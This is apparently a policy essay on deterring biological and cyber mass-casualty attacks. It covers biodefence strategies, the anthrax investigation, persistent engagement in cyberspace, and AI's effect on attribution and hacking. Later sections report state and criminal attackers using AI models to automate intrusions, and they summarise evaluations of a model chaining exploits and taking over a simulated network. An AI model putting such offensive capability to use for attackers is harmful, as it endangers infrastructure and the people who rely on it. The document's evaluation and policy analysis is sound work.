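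Alison Tamasi, one of the officials behind the new strategy, called it "a big pivot" from the Army's 2021 version because it makes biodefence a task for the whole service (Vincent, 2026, *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats*). But the U.S. Army's *Army Biological Defense Strategy* (2021) had already called for "unified effort across the whole Army", so the new strategy changes declared policy only modestly. The sequencers are also a small change in the Army's forces, and that change will become large only if the Army keeps paying for equipment and training until 2035.

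Two research institutes published more ambitious plans that August, though neither can commit the government to anything. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) recommends nine measures. Three would restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and a fourth would extend the screening of people who order biological materials. Two would look for misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments. The other three (early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks) are meant to deter attacks. RAND expects cutting off materials and information to work best against a lone attacker with few resources, and thinks a state or well-funded group is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught.

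Having many measures helps because their effects can multiply. If four of them each independently halved an attacker's chance of success, that chance would fall from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent, which would deter even the attacker in the table who does not care about punishment. But the measures may fail together. A capable model that anybody can download would let an attacker avoid both the access controls and the monitoring. RAND also warns that several measures lose their effect if only the United States adopts them.

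A team at Harvard's Belfer Center led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was President Joe Biden's homeland security adviser, proposes "deterrence by resilience". This strategy aims to discourage attackers by making the country quick to detect an outbreak, treat its victims and recover. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) recommends a nationwide monitoring system that would test wastewater and read all the genetic material in a sample, so that it could find a pathogen nobody was looking for. A trust fund would pay for the system over many years, with extra money released automatically in an emergency. The team also wants factories, drug trials and decision-making procedures kept ready so that the response has a "warm start".

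The team says that denial and punishment are no longer enough, but the resilience they describe is mostly denial. They want attackers to doubt that misuse will "succeed, scale, or produce a strategic advantage", which is the purpose of denial. Their emphasis on recovery is a useful addition because it reduces the benefit of a successful attack (*B*) rather than its chance of success. Recovery would do more to discourage a state that wanted to cripple the economy than a group that wanted to kill a few hundred people and frighten everyone else. The anthrax letters, for example, killed only five people but helped to transform the federal budget.

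The government moved funds in September, when the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of medical research, signed an agreement on vaccines, drugs and diagnostics. The agreement lets NIH transfer money to the military for advanced development, according to Edwards (2026), *DOW, NIH Ink Agreement to Advance Medical Countermeasures Development*. Officials reportedly considered moving $1.9 billion and settled on about $700 million. This changes who spends the money and perhaps what they buy, but Congress had already appropriated it for NIH, so the country is not necessarily spending more on biodefence.

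Other specialists think the government's capacity and the offices that deal with these weapons have been shrinking. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2026) calls on the government to "reverse the decline of the biodefense enterprise" and to create a White House office to oversee biodefence budgets across agencies. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) likewise recommends restoring the White House's capacity and updating national strategies. If these critics are right, officials are promising a stronger deterrent while cutting the staff needed to provide it.

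### Mauroni's objections

Al Mauroni, the specialist who objected with April Arnold to planning around merely possible attacks, is scathing about most of this work. In *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (2026), he complains that officials and think tanks exaggerate biological threats, ignore what the government already does, and then offer "new" ideas that sound impressive but "ultimately change nothing".

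He has a point that the idea isn't new. The Army announced much the same ambition in 2021, and the Belfer Center has given denial a new name. But the idea may still be worth repeating, because the shortfalls that COVID-19 exposed suggest the government had never properly carried it out.

Mauroni also objects to treating natural disease and biological weapons as one problem. He jokes that news reports illustrated the Army strategy with soldiers in protective masks, although the strategy is largely about pandemics, and he doubts that Army leaders will invest much in either problem. The two do need different defences. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so a unit under attack needs masks and detectors before the cloud arrives, and then antibiotics. In a pandemic, it needs isolation, testing and a vaccine. A military that bought only medicines would be poorly prepared for an anthrax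 attack.

The Army's officials reply that an outbreak can stop troops from deploying whatever its cause. A laboratory that can identify an unknown virus is useful in both natural outbreaks and attacks, and it gets regular practice because natural outbreaks are much more common. Preparing for both together is reasonable for detection and treatment, but much less so for protective equipment and for deterrence, since a natural virus cannot be deterred.

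Mauroni questions the NIH agreement. He asks why the Pentagon needs to manage pandemic influenza research when the health department has its own programmes and already has an arrangement for working with the military. He notes that neither department announced the deal, and he wants Congress to investigate. Supporters could answer that the military's biodefence programme is short of money and NIH has billions. That explains why the Pentagon would want the deal, but it does not show that the military would do the research better.

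The best reply to the charge of exaggeration comes from RAND's researchers, who point out that some safeguards take years to build and test. This lead time is a strong reason to start on measures the country would want anyway, such as wastewater monitoring, but a weaker reason to develop a costly drug against an agent that nobody may ever use.

Mauroni does not oppose biodefence itself. He has praised Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy and wishes the United States had the courage to follow it. The Council on Strategic Risks, an American research group, says in an assessment carried by Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* that the strategy implicitly adopts deterrence by denial. A government can evidently practise denial without talking much about deterrence, by preparing for disease in general and letting potential attackers draw their own conclusions.

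### The anthrax investigation

Kadlec's threat can deter only an attacker who expects to be found. The FBI's search for whoever mailed the anthrax letters in September and October 2001 is the best-documented example of how hard finding an attacker can be. The investigation took more than eight years, even though the crime took place in the United States, the letters made the attack obvious, and the FBI could search laboratories and compel witnesses to testify.

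Scientists soon established that the bacteria belonged to the Ames strain, which many American laboratories used. Investigators then concentrated on people with the right skills and access. In 2002 the attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill, a former Army laboratory scientist, a "person of interest". Hatfill had nothing to do with the letters. The government cleared him in 2008, after agreeing to a settlement worth $5.8 million.

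The breakthrough came when scientists grew bacteria from the letters and saw that a few colonies looked different from the rest because they carried mutations. Researchers developed tests for four of these mutations and applied them to more than a thousand samples of the Ames strain from laboratories in the United States and abroad. Eight samples had all four mutations, and the FBI traced every one of them to a flask at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory, in the care of the microbiologist Bruce Ivins.

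The flask alone did not identify the attacker, because more than a hundred people could have had access to it. The FBI ruled out the others by ordinary detective work and cited Ivins's late nights in the laboratory before the mailings, his troubled mental state and what it considered attempts to mislead investigators. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The government closed the case in February 2010 and named him as the sole culprit.

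A year later a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the laboratory work. It concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but the committee thought the Justice Department had overstated its strength, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The committee did not examine the detective work, so its report does not determine whether Ivins was guilty.

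For deterrence, the delay in identifying an attacker matters as much as doubt about who it was. In the first months after the 2001 anthrax letters, when a president would have had to decide how to respond, the evidence pointed to an American laboratory strain, but some senior officials blamed Iraq. If the letters had killed 50,000 people, the president would have been under enormous pressure to retaliate, and Iraq, the most popular suspect, was innocent. The search for the source also relied on a collection of samples that laboratories under American jurisdiction had to contribute to, and a foreign government would not have handed over its own samples for comparison.

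Amanda Moodie Muldowney, another contributor to NTI's collection, points out that naming a violator, even correctly, harms the victim and other countries as well as the violator, which is one reason governments may prefer not to do it. In the same volume, Gregory Lewis treats attribution as a partial deterrent. The high rates of attribution that Lieber and Press found are little reassurance about biological attacks, because they come mostly from bombings and shootings, where the deaths were clearly not natural.

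### What AI does to attribution

AI can help investigators at several stages. The Pentagon's SPADES system uses machine learning to identify unknown organisms among all the genetic material in a sample, as DVIDS's *The Shield and The Spear* describes. The next step is to look for traces of genetic engineering. An intelligence research programme called FELIX developed tools for this, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to turn the programme into a permanent service. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense added AI to its technology priorities for biodefence, partly for its use in microbial forensics (*An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, 2026). AI companies' records of what people asked their models could also become evidence, as phone records are now.

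AI can help attackers hide too. The FBI found the flask by comparing the anthrax in the letters with possible ancestors in laboratory collections. A virus designed with an AI model and built from synthetic DNA might have no ancestor in any collection, although the DNA order could leave a record. Someone could also ask a model to imitate the methods of a particular country's scientists in the hope that investigators would blame that country.

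AI seems likely to help more with identifying an agent than with identifying who released it. A sequencer and a good database can identify an agent within a day or so. Finding the attacker depends on access to people, places and records, which software cannot supply. An AI system's judgment would also have to convince allies, and perhaps a court. If outside scientists could doubt four well-understood genetic tests, a government would find it even harder to justify a war with a probability from a model whose reasoning nobody can fully explain.

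An attacker may also deny an attack to make retaliation awkward, even when fairly sure that the victim knows who did it. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked cadets at the US Military Academy how the United States should respond to hypothetical attacks. Some of the attacks were deniable because the attacker used a proxy group or cyber means.

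The deniable attacks made the cadets more likely to favour escalation, but they chose less intense responses. Sukin and Hedgecock suggest that a target that backs down invites more attacks, and that hitting a proxy does little harm to its sponsor, so escalating may look like the only way to restore deterrence. Deniability also makes a severe response harder to defend to the public and to other countries.

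These effects give an attacker opposing incentives. Suppose an open attack has a 40 per cent chance of provoking retaliation that inflicts a loss of 200, for an expected loss of 80. If deniability raises the chance to 60 per cent but cuts the loss to 100, the expected loss falls to 60, and the attacker does better to deny the attack even though retaliation is more likely. If deniability cuts the loss only to 150, the expected loss rises to 90, and the attacker does better to act openly. The experiment shows the direction of both effects among cadets, but not which would be larger in a real crisis.

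Cadets are a better sample than the general public for studying military judgment, but they are young, they were not under pressure, and presidents rather than officers make such decisions. The study also did not cover disease. Its respondents knew that an attack had happened, while a president facing a strange outbreak might have to decide whether to prepare for retaliation before anyone knew whether the outbreak was an attack, an accident or natural.

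## Cyber attack: from deterrence to constant operations

A hacker can be as hard to identify as someone who releases a pathogen, and hackers strike far more often. The United States first tried to deter them by threatening retaliation. In 2018 it largely gave up on using threats to deter everyday attacks and began operating continuously in its adversaries' networks.

The fear is much older than either policy. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager accidentally hacks into the computers that control American nuclear weapons, and ordered a review of whether this could happen. His 1984 directive warned that foreign countries were already extensively using the technology to break into such systems (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023). In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, spoke of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", an attack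 that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Nobody had yet carried out such an attack. The best-known destructive operation until then was Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges and which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel.

### Threats of retaliation

In 2011 Barack Obama's administration reserved the right to respond to hostile acts in cyberspace with any necessary means, including military force. In September 2014 NATO's leaders declared that a cyber attack on a member could trigger Article 5, the promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and that they would decide case by case. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, complains that the allies have apparently never seriously discussed how bad an attack would have to be. The vagueness may worry a cautious attacker, which is the purpose of calculated ambiguity, but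 it also leaves the allies to argue about the threshold during a crisis.

The attacks that followed were smaller than the one Panetta had described. Chinese hackers stole the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US government. Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015, and the next year they stole and leaked emails during the American election. Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing for Good Authority, found that the US government had mostly responded to cyber attacks with diplomatic, legal or economic measures. Officials playing crisis wargames were more likely to ignore a cyber attack than to respond with force.

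### The turn of 2018

Many of the ideas behind the new approach came from the political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett. Deterrence aims to keep an opponent from acting, and a nuclear force can do that while sitting unused for decades. Fischerkeller and Harknett argued that cyberspace does not allow this kind of stand-off, because rivals' networks are always connected and new weaknesses appear whenever somebody installs or changes software. A state that waits for an attack before acting leaves those weaknesses for its rivals to exploit.

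They also thought that attackers gain ground gradually, like Schelling's child wading into the water. No single theft or intrusion justifies a war, but hundreds of them can shift the balance between two countries. Threats are also hard to make convincing in cyberspace. A government can parade its missiles without making them less useful, but if it reveals how it would break into a rival's power grid, the rival can fix the weakness.

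Their alternative was persistent engagement, or operating continuously against adversaries' networks. The Pentagon's cyber strategy of September 2018 called its version "defend forward" and promised to disrupt malicious activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. In a "hunt forward" mission, for example, an American team visits a partner country at its invitation, searches its networks for intruders and often publishes samples of their malware so that companies elsewhere can block it. Other operations are more aggressive. During the November 2018 elections, the US military's Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian company that spread political propaganda.

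Suppose a hacking group spends 100 on a set of tools and gains 10 from each intrusion. If it can use the tools 30 times before anyone discovers them, it gains 300. If an American team finds and publishes them after six intrusions, the group gains only 60, less than it spent. The team doesn't have to threaten the group or know who its members are. Persistent engagement thus makes attacks more expensive and less likely to succeed, even if the chance of punishment stays close to zero.

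This was a real change of doctrine. A presidential memorandum in August 2018 made it easier for the military to get approval for cyber operations, and Congress confirmed that secret ones were a normal military activity. But Washington did not abandon deterrence. In the White House's *National Cyber Strategy* (2018), published the same month as the Pentagon's, President Donald Trump still promised to "deter and, if necessary, punish" those who used cyber tools maliciously. Persistent engagement was mainly for the attacks that threats of retaliation had failed to stop.

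### What critics answer

In a 2019 study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen argued that cyber operations had rarely achieved much or led to escalation. "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them," they wrote. They feared that the new policy would make escalation more likely without making the operations more effective. Kreps and Schneider were more favourable, as long as the aim was to disable an adversary's equipment rather than to frighten the adversary into stopping.

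The second half of Valeriano and Jensen's line is less of a problem for persistent engagement than it seems, because the strategy's supporters expected each operation to make attacks harder, not to deter the next one. A better test is whether adversaries achieve less than they otherwise would, though nobody can observe that directly. Eight years of constant operations have not kept China, the most capable adversary, out of critical American networks. In April 2026 Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, told Congress that China was placing disruptive tools inside American infrastructure for use in a future conflict. Her *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026) calls China "undeterred" and describes Chinese hackers who persist even after they are discovered.

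Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, find that conflict within cyberspace has steadily intensified but has not yet spread beyond it. They divide specialists into "doubters", who point to this record, and "worriers", who think the future may be more dangerous. One reason the doubters give is that states fear retaliation for an attack that kills people. If this is right, deterrence has prevented the most serious attacks but not the rest.

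Those who worry about escalation reply that the record comes mostly from years when the major powers were not close to war. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. In a mild dispute, an operation can ease tensions because it lets a leader retaliate without killing anyone. In a severe crisis, a rival that discovers an American team inside its military network could see the intrusion as the first move of a war. Persistent engagement places such teams in rivals' networks in peacetime, and they may still be there when a crisis begins.

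### Means or effects?

A threat to bomb in response to a cyber attack is believable only if a president would carry it out, and that depends partly on the public. Kreps and Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans, recruited online, to read about an attack on infrastructure. According to Schneider's *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, there were nine versions of an attack on a power plant, each pairing a method (hacking, a conventional strike or a nuclear weapon) with a result (economic damage, loss of life or radioactive fallout). If people judge an attack by its effects, the weapon should make no difference when the damage is the same.

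In scenarios where an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if the attackers had used hacking, compared with 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one. If the researchers split their sample evenly, only about 120 people read each version, so the 13-point gap between hacking and a conventional attack has a margin of error of about 12 points. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because respondents were less willing to retaliate for cyber attacks in general.

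Kreps and Schneider suggest that people cannot picture thousands of deaths from a cyber attack, or that hacking is less frightening because it involves no bombs or bullets. The second explanation is doubtful because *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study, cites research that found similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism. Kreps and Schneider also point out that it is harder to identify who carried out a cyber attack than who launched an airstrike, which may make people hesitate to retaliate.

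Atherton's *Ladder Theory Part II* describes another study, in which people generally preferred to answer cyber attacks with cyber attacks, with some pressure for harsher responses as the damage grew. These findings give some support to the designers of the 2018 policy, who doubted that enemies would believe threats of military force. They are weaker evidence about a real catastrophe, because a public that had just lost thousands of people might care much less about how the attackers had done it.

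### A wargame about nuclear command

Many specialists have worried most about hackers getting into the systems that control nuclear weapons. According to *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, fear of such a breach could alone push a government to use its weapons before it loses them. Schneider and her co-authors tested this idea in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, held at military colleges, universities and other places in several countries. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience.

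Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed border region and moved in security forces. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, and no opponent could react to it.

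The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a secret way into the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably stop it from launching. They told some teams that the neighbour had an exploit against their own system. The two descriptions were almost identical, and both warned that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario |
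|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | – |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | – |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with an exploit did. These percentages represent about ten teams, so the difference between 21% and 11% could easily be chance, but the difference between teams with and without an exploit probably is not.

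Fear of being hacked did not make anyone strike first. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Several doubted that their own weapons would work, whereas teams with an exploit tended to trust it, although they had received the same warnings about uncertainty. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and all but four of those plans included a cyber attack on its command system. About 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

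Some teams responded to their vulnerability by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch decision. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had only hacked the command system. These measures protect a country's ability to retaliate, but they also make an accidental launch more likely.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than anything a state is likely to have, so the game does not show how often real leaders would rely on one. The game also left out some of the ways a nuclear war might start by mistake. A real government might find spying software in its warning system and wrongly conclude that an attack has begun, but the players knew what the neighbour could do. The result is still a useful warning about AI, because if models find many more ways into military systems,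 the greater danger may be that a government believes it can safely disarm its rival.

### Catching deterrence in the act

Successful deterrence is normally invisible, but *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a wargame called Tantalus that makes it observable. Each player chooses an action and then sees any threats from the others. If a threat concerns the chosen action, the player may change it before it takes effect. The researchers can therefore count the players who chose to attack but then didn't. The data cover 1,090 players in 394 games.

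After a threat, players abandoned planned cyber attacks about as often as planned conventional ones. Threats of cyber retaliation worked less well than nuclear threats. Surprisingly, players made threats much less often when they faced a possible cyber attack than when they faced a physical one, apparently because they regarded hacking as inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that governments are neglecting an effective way to deter cyber attacks.

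This is the best experimental evidence against the pessimism of 2018, but players chose when to make threats, so they may have threatened cyber attackers mainly when they expected to succeed. A government also has to know that someone may be planning an attack and whom to warn, which is often the hardest part in cyberspace. The result applies better to a rival state considering an attack on the power grid than to thousands of small intrusions. Persistent engagement was designed for the small intrusions, so both approaches could be right for different kinds of attack.

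### Claude Mythos and the attacks of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company instead gave the model to a few large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

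Attackers can do little with a software flaw until someone writes an exploit for it, which used to take experts days or weeks. In one test, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to break out of a web browser and take control of the computer underneath, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several hacking tests and that its release had caused no disaster. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and found some support for both sides. Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was about seven months ahead of the existing trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws, because the companies in Project Glasswing had also started spending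 far more on looking for them.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack. Taking over the institute's simulated company network required 32 steps, from first entry to full control. The model completed all of them in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the previous best model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls this a "step up" in a field that was already moving quickly. But the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, Tom Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT. The model also failed a separate test that simulated the controls of an industrial plant.

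People were already using weaker models for real attacks. In 2025, hackers working for the Chinese state used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of an operation. Early in 2026, a single attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations, breaking into hundreds of servers and stealing hundreds of millions of citizen records in less than two months. IAPS also cites figures showing that the average time between when a flaw is announced and when it is first used in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Some of that fall is probably an artefact, because only the older flaws have had time to attract a first attack years after they were announced. But defenders clearly have less time than they did, and in one survey only 15% of organisations that run industrial equipment installed security updates at least monthly.

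In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked increase since September in incidents where attackers used AI tools that can probe a network by themselves. The rise coincided with the appearance of free tools of this kind, which security staff use to test their own defences, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers combined the tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones, and some attacks knocked services offline, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

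The tools used basic methods, looking for systems that were reachable from the internet and trying lists of weak passwords. The NCSC had earlier forecast that the most important effect of AI by 2027 would be help with finding flaws and writing exploits, but the attackers of autumn 2026 mostly did not need that help. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, said that incidents would rise "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could exploit old weaknesses on a new scale (ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*).

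In the twelve months to August 2026, the year before the increase, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Comparing these figures with the following year's should show whether AI is producing more serious attacks or only more attacks.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicted the second, and pointed out that more attacks can be dangerous even if no single attack is more severe. If each attack has a one-in-10,000 chance of accidentally doing enough damage to bring military retaliation, the chance of at least one such accident is about 10% with 1,000 attacks a year and about 63% with 10,000. But the paper also suggests that if AI makes hacking easier, victims may prefer to hack back, which would keep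 the conflict inside cyberspace.

### What Washington changed

The White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) on 6 March, a month before Mythos Preview came out. The strategy promises to use the "full suite" of defensive and offensive operations, to defeat hackers before they break into American networks, and to respond outside cyberspace when necessary. It also calls for rapidly adopting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to defend networks and disrupt attackers.

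Most of this was familiar. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) observes that each of the strategy's six parts mirrors earlier policy, and CPO Magazine, which covers data security, noted that the strategy resembles "defend forward". The threat of a military response goes back to 2011. The most novel idea is to give private companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". The strategy does not say that this includes letting companies break into other people's computers, which would be a large change.

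The *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), which the head of Cyber Command gave to senators on 28 April, describes an organisation doing more of the same work. Rudd said his command was in "daily contact" with malicious hackers and had carried out more than two dozen hunt-forward missions in 2025. It was using AI to find and exploit weaknesses with "greater speed and scale", and some pilot projects were already affecting operations. He said his forces were ready but too few for the threat. A reform called CYBERCOM 2.0 is changing how the military recruits and trains them. The defence secretary approved it in the autumn of 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, to deal with long-standing problems in keeping skilled people.

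Other officials have made much larger claims. Paul Lyons, Sutton's deputy, said that models like Mythos amounted to "not evolutionary warfare, but revolutionary warfare", according to CyberScoop's *Pentagon cyber official calls advanced AI ‘revolutionary warfare’*. But he then said that the department was still working out what legal authorities it needed. By his account, the government had not yet decided whether AI required anything like its 2018 change to who could approve an operation. The Pentagon was also using Mythos mainly to look for weaknesses, which is an old task.

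Funding and staffing have changed a little more. In 2026 Cyber Command had dedicated funding for AI for the first time, and Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its first chief AI officer, was building systems that let operators switch between models from different companies. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, he ruled out using AI without human control: "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". A person who must approve each operation can supervise only a limited number, while less scrupulous attackers can let their tools run all night. If Cyber Command drops the requirement for human control to keep up, AI will have changed its doctrine as well as its funding and staffing.

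Lori Reynolds, a retired general who led the Marine Corps' cyber forces, thinks AI is already straining persistent engagement, which assumed a small number of sophisticated adversaries. She now calls the approach "insufficient by itself". In the earlier example, if AI cuts the cost of a new set of hacking tools from 100 to 20, a group that gains 60 before discovery makes a profit, and defenders would have to expose the tools after a single intrusion to make the group lose money. A group that downloads its tools for free loses nothing when somebody publishes them. Constant operations should still work against Chinese or Russian state hackers who have spent years getting into a network, but will do much less against the kind of attack that spread in the autumn of 2026.

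Reynolds wants the armed forces to keep confronting adversaries far from home but also to learn to "fight hurt", or carry on after a successful attack. Britain has put new money into this kind of denial, including £60 million for the first phase of a national Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre to look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy. Against attacks that exploit weak passwords and neglected updates, this is probably a better use of money than more offensive teams.

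The most urgent change in defence came on December 2nd, when the National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, which protects data with methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software update cannot fix them, but they do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. They have moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

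Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves that a software update comes from its maker. A government that could secretly break it might read a rival's communications or send malicious updates to the rival's power companies. The NSA eavesdrops on foreign governments as well as protecting American networks, so it could have had reasons to keep quiet. Its public call to switch quickly suggests that it expects other countries to make the same discoveries. Switching cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded and may be able to read later.

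Even here, AI has mostly changed the timetable. The March strategy had already called for post-quantum cryptography because of quantum computers. Across cyber policy, American officials are so far doing what they had decided to do in 2018 or earlier, with more urgency and better tools. But there is pressure for a different doctrine, because the number of attackers is growing faster than a force of trained operators can.

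### Deaths from cyber attacks

No publicly known cyber attack has killed people in large numbers. When a cyber attack cut power in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it within hours, partly by working the equipment by hand. The clearest link to a death is a 2024 attack by criminals on a company that tests blood for London hospitals. A hospital trust later said that a patient had died unexpectedly and that a long wait for a blood result was one of the causes. Stolen data and disabled computers have cost companies billions of dollars, but it is misleading to group these losses with the mass deaths that nerve gas can cause.

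The strongest reason to keep cyber attack among the mass-casualty threats is what a state might do during a war. Chinese hackers have prepared to disrupt American infrastructure, and an attack that shut down electricity and water across a region for weeks in winter could kill many people. The attacker would have to control industrial equipment in many places at once and stop engineers from repairing it. A few states may be able to do this. Neither the lone attacker in Mexico, who stole records, nor the attackers of autumn 2026, who guessed passwords, showed that ability.

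Mythos Preview's failure on the simulated industrial plant suggests that AI had not closed this gap by April. But the British government estimated at the time that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every four months, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. If a model that anyone can download passes that test, small groups will be much closer to being able to carry out the kind of attack Panetta described, although they will still have to keep the power off long enough for people to die.

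## Government control of AI models and threats against rival AI projects

The most direct way to stop a small group from attacking with an AI model is to prevent it from getting the model. Governments have long taken this approach to weapons through non-proliferation, which means stopping the spread of the materials, equipment and knowledge needed to make them. Non-proliferation increases the money and effort an attack requires (*C*) and lowers its chance of success (*p*), whether or not the attacker fears punishment.

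### What non-proliferation needs

This approach is best suited to nuclear weapons. Making one requires several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, and the reactors and enrichment plants that produce these materials are hard to hide.

Cooperative Threat Reduction began in 1991, when Congress agreed to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. In 1994 an American team packed up nearly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a factory in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee, where no one could buy it. This was possible because the uranium's location was known and Kazakhstan wanted help.

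President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003. Its members agree to stop and search ships and aircraft they suspect of carrying unconventional weapons or parts for them. That October, officials diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. People still argue about whether the initiative deserves credit for the seizure, but the method only works on cargo that has to cross a border.

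The UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, after the exposure of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had sold nuclear technology abroad. It requires every government to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard the relevant materials and to control exports. It binds all UN members, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which binds only the countries that join it. But the resolution depends on governments to police their own territory, and many lack the money or staff to do so.

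These tools were poorly suited to germs even before AI, because germs multiply, occur in nature and grow in equipment with many ordinary uses. A trained AI model is even harder to contain, because it is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has it can copy and send across a border in hours. But its production is easier to control than that of germs. Making the file takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can produce, in data centres large enough to see from space. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China for this reason.

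Most of the leading American companies also keep their weights secret and run the models for customers over the internet, so they can refuse customers, watch for misuse or shut a model down. A government can therefore control a model through the chips before training, and through the company afterwards for as long as it has the only copy.

### From a race to a review

Donald Trump loosened federal control of AI at the start of his second term, rescinding Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day. In July 2025 his administration published an AI Action Plan. The government's page for it, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and lists its aims as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security.

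The plan did include some non-proliferation measures. Officials wanted stricter enforcement of the chip controls, government tests of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), and a rule requiring federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. But they also encouraged American companies to publish models that anyone could download.

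Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too good at hacking for general release, made the administration more cautious. On 5 May 2026 the administration announced that several developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. Officials were also drafting a presidential order. An early version would have made testing compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

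A later draft made it voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Trump invited AI executives to watch him sign the order in late May, then cancelled the signing. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the order overnight (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

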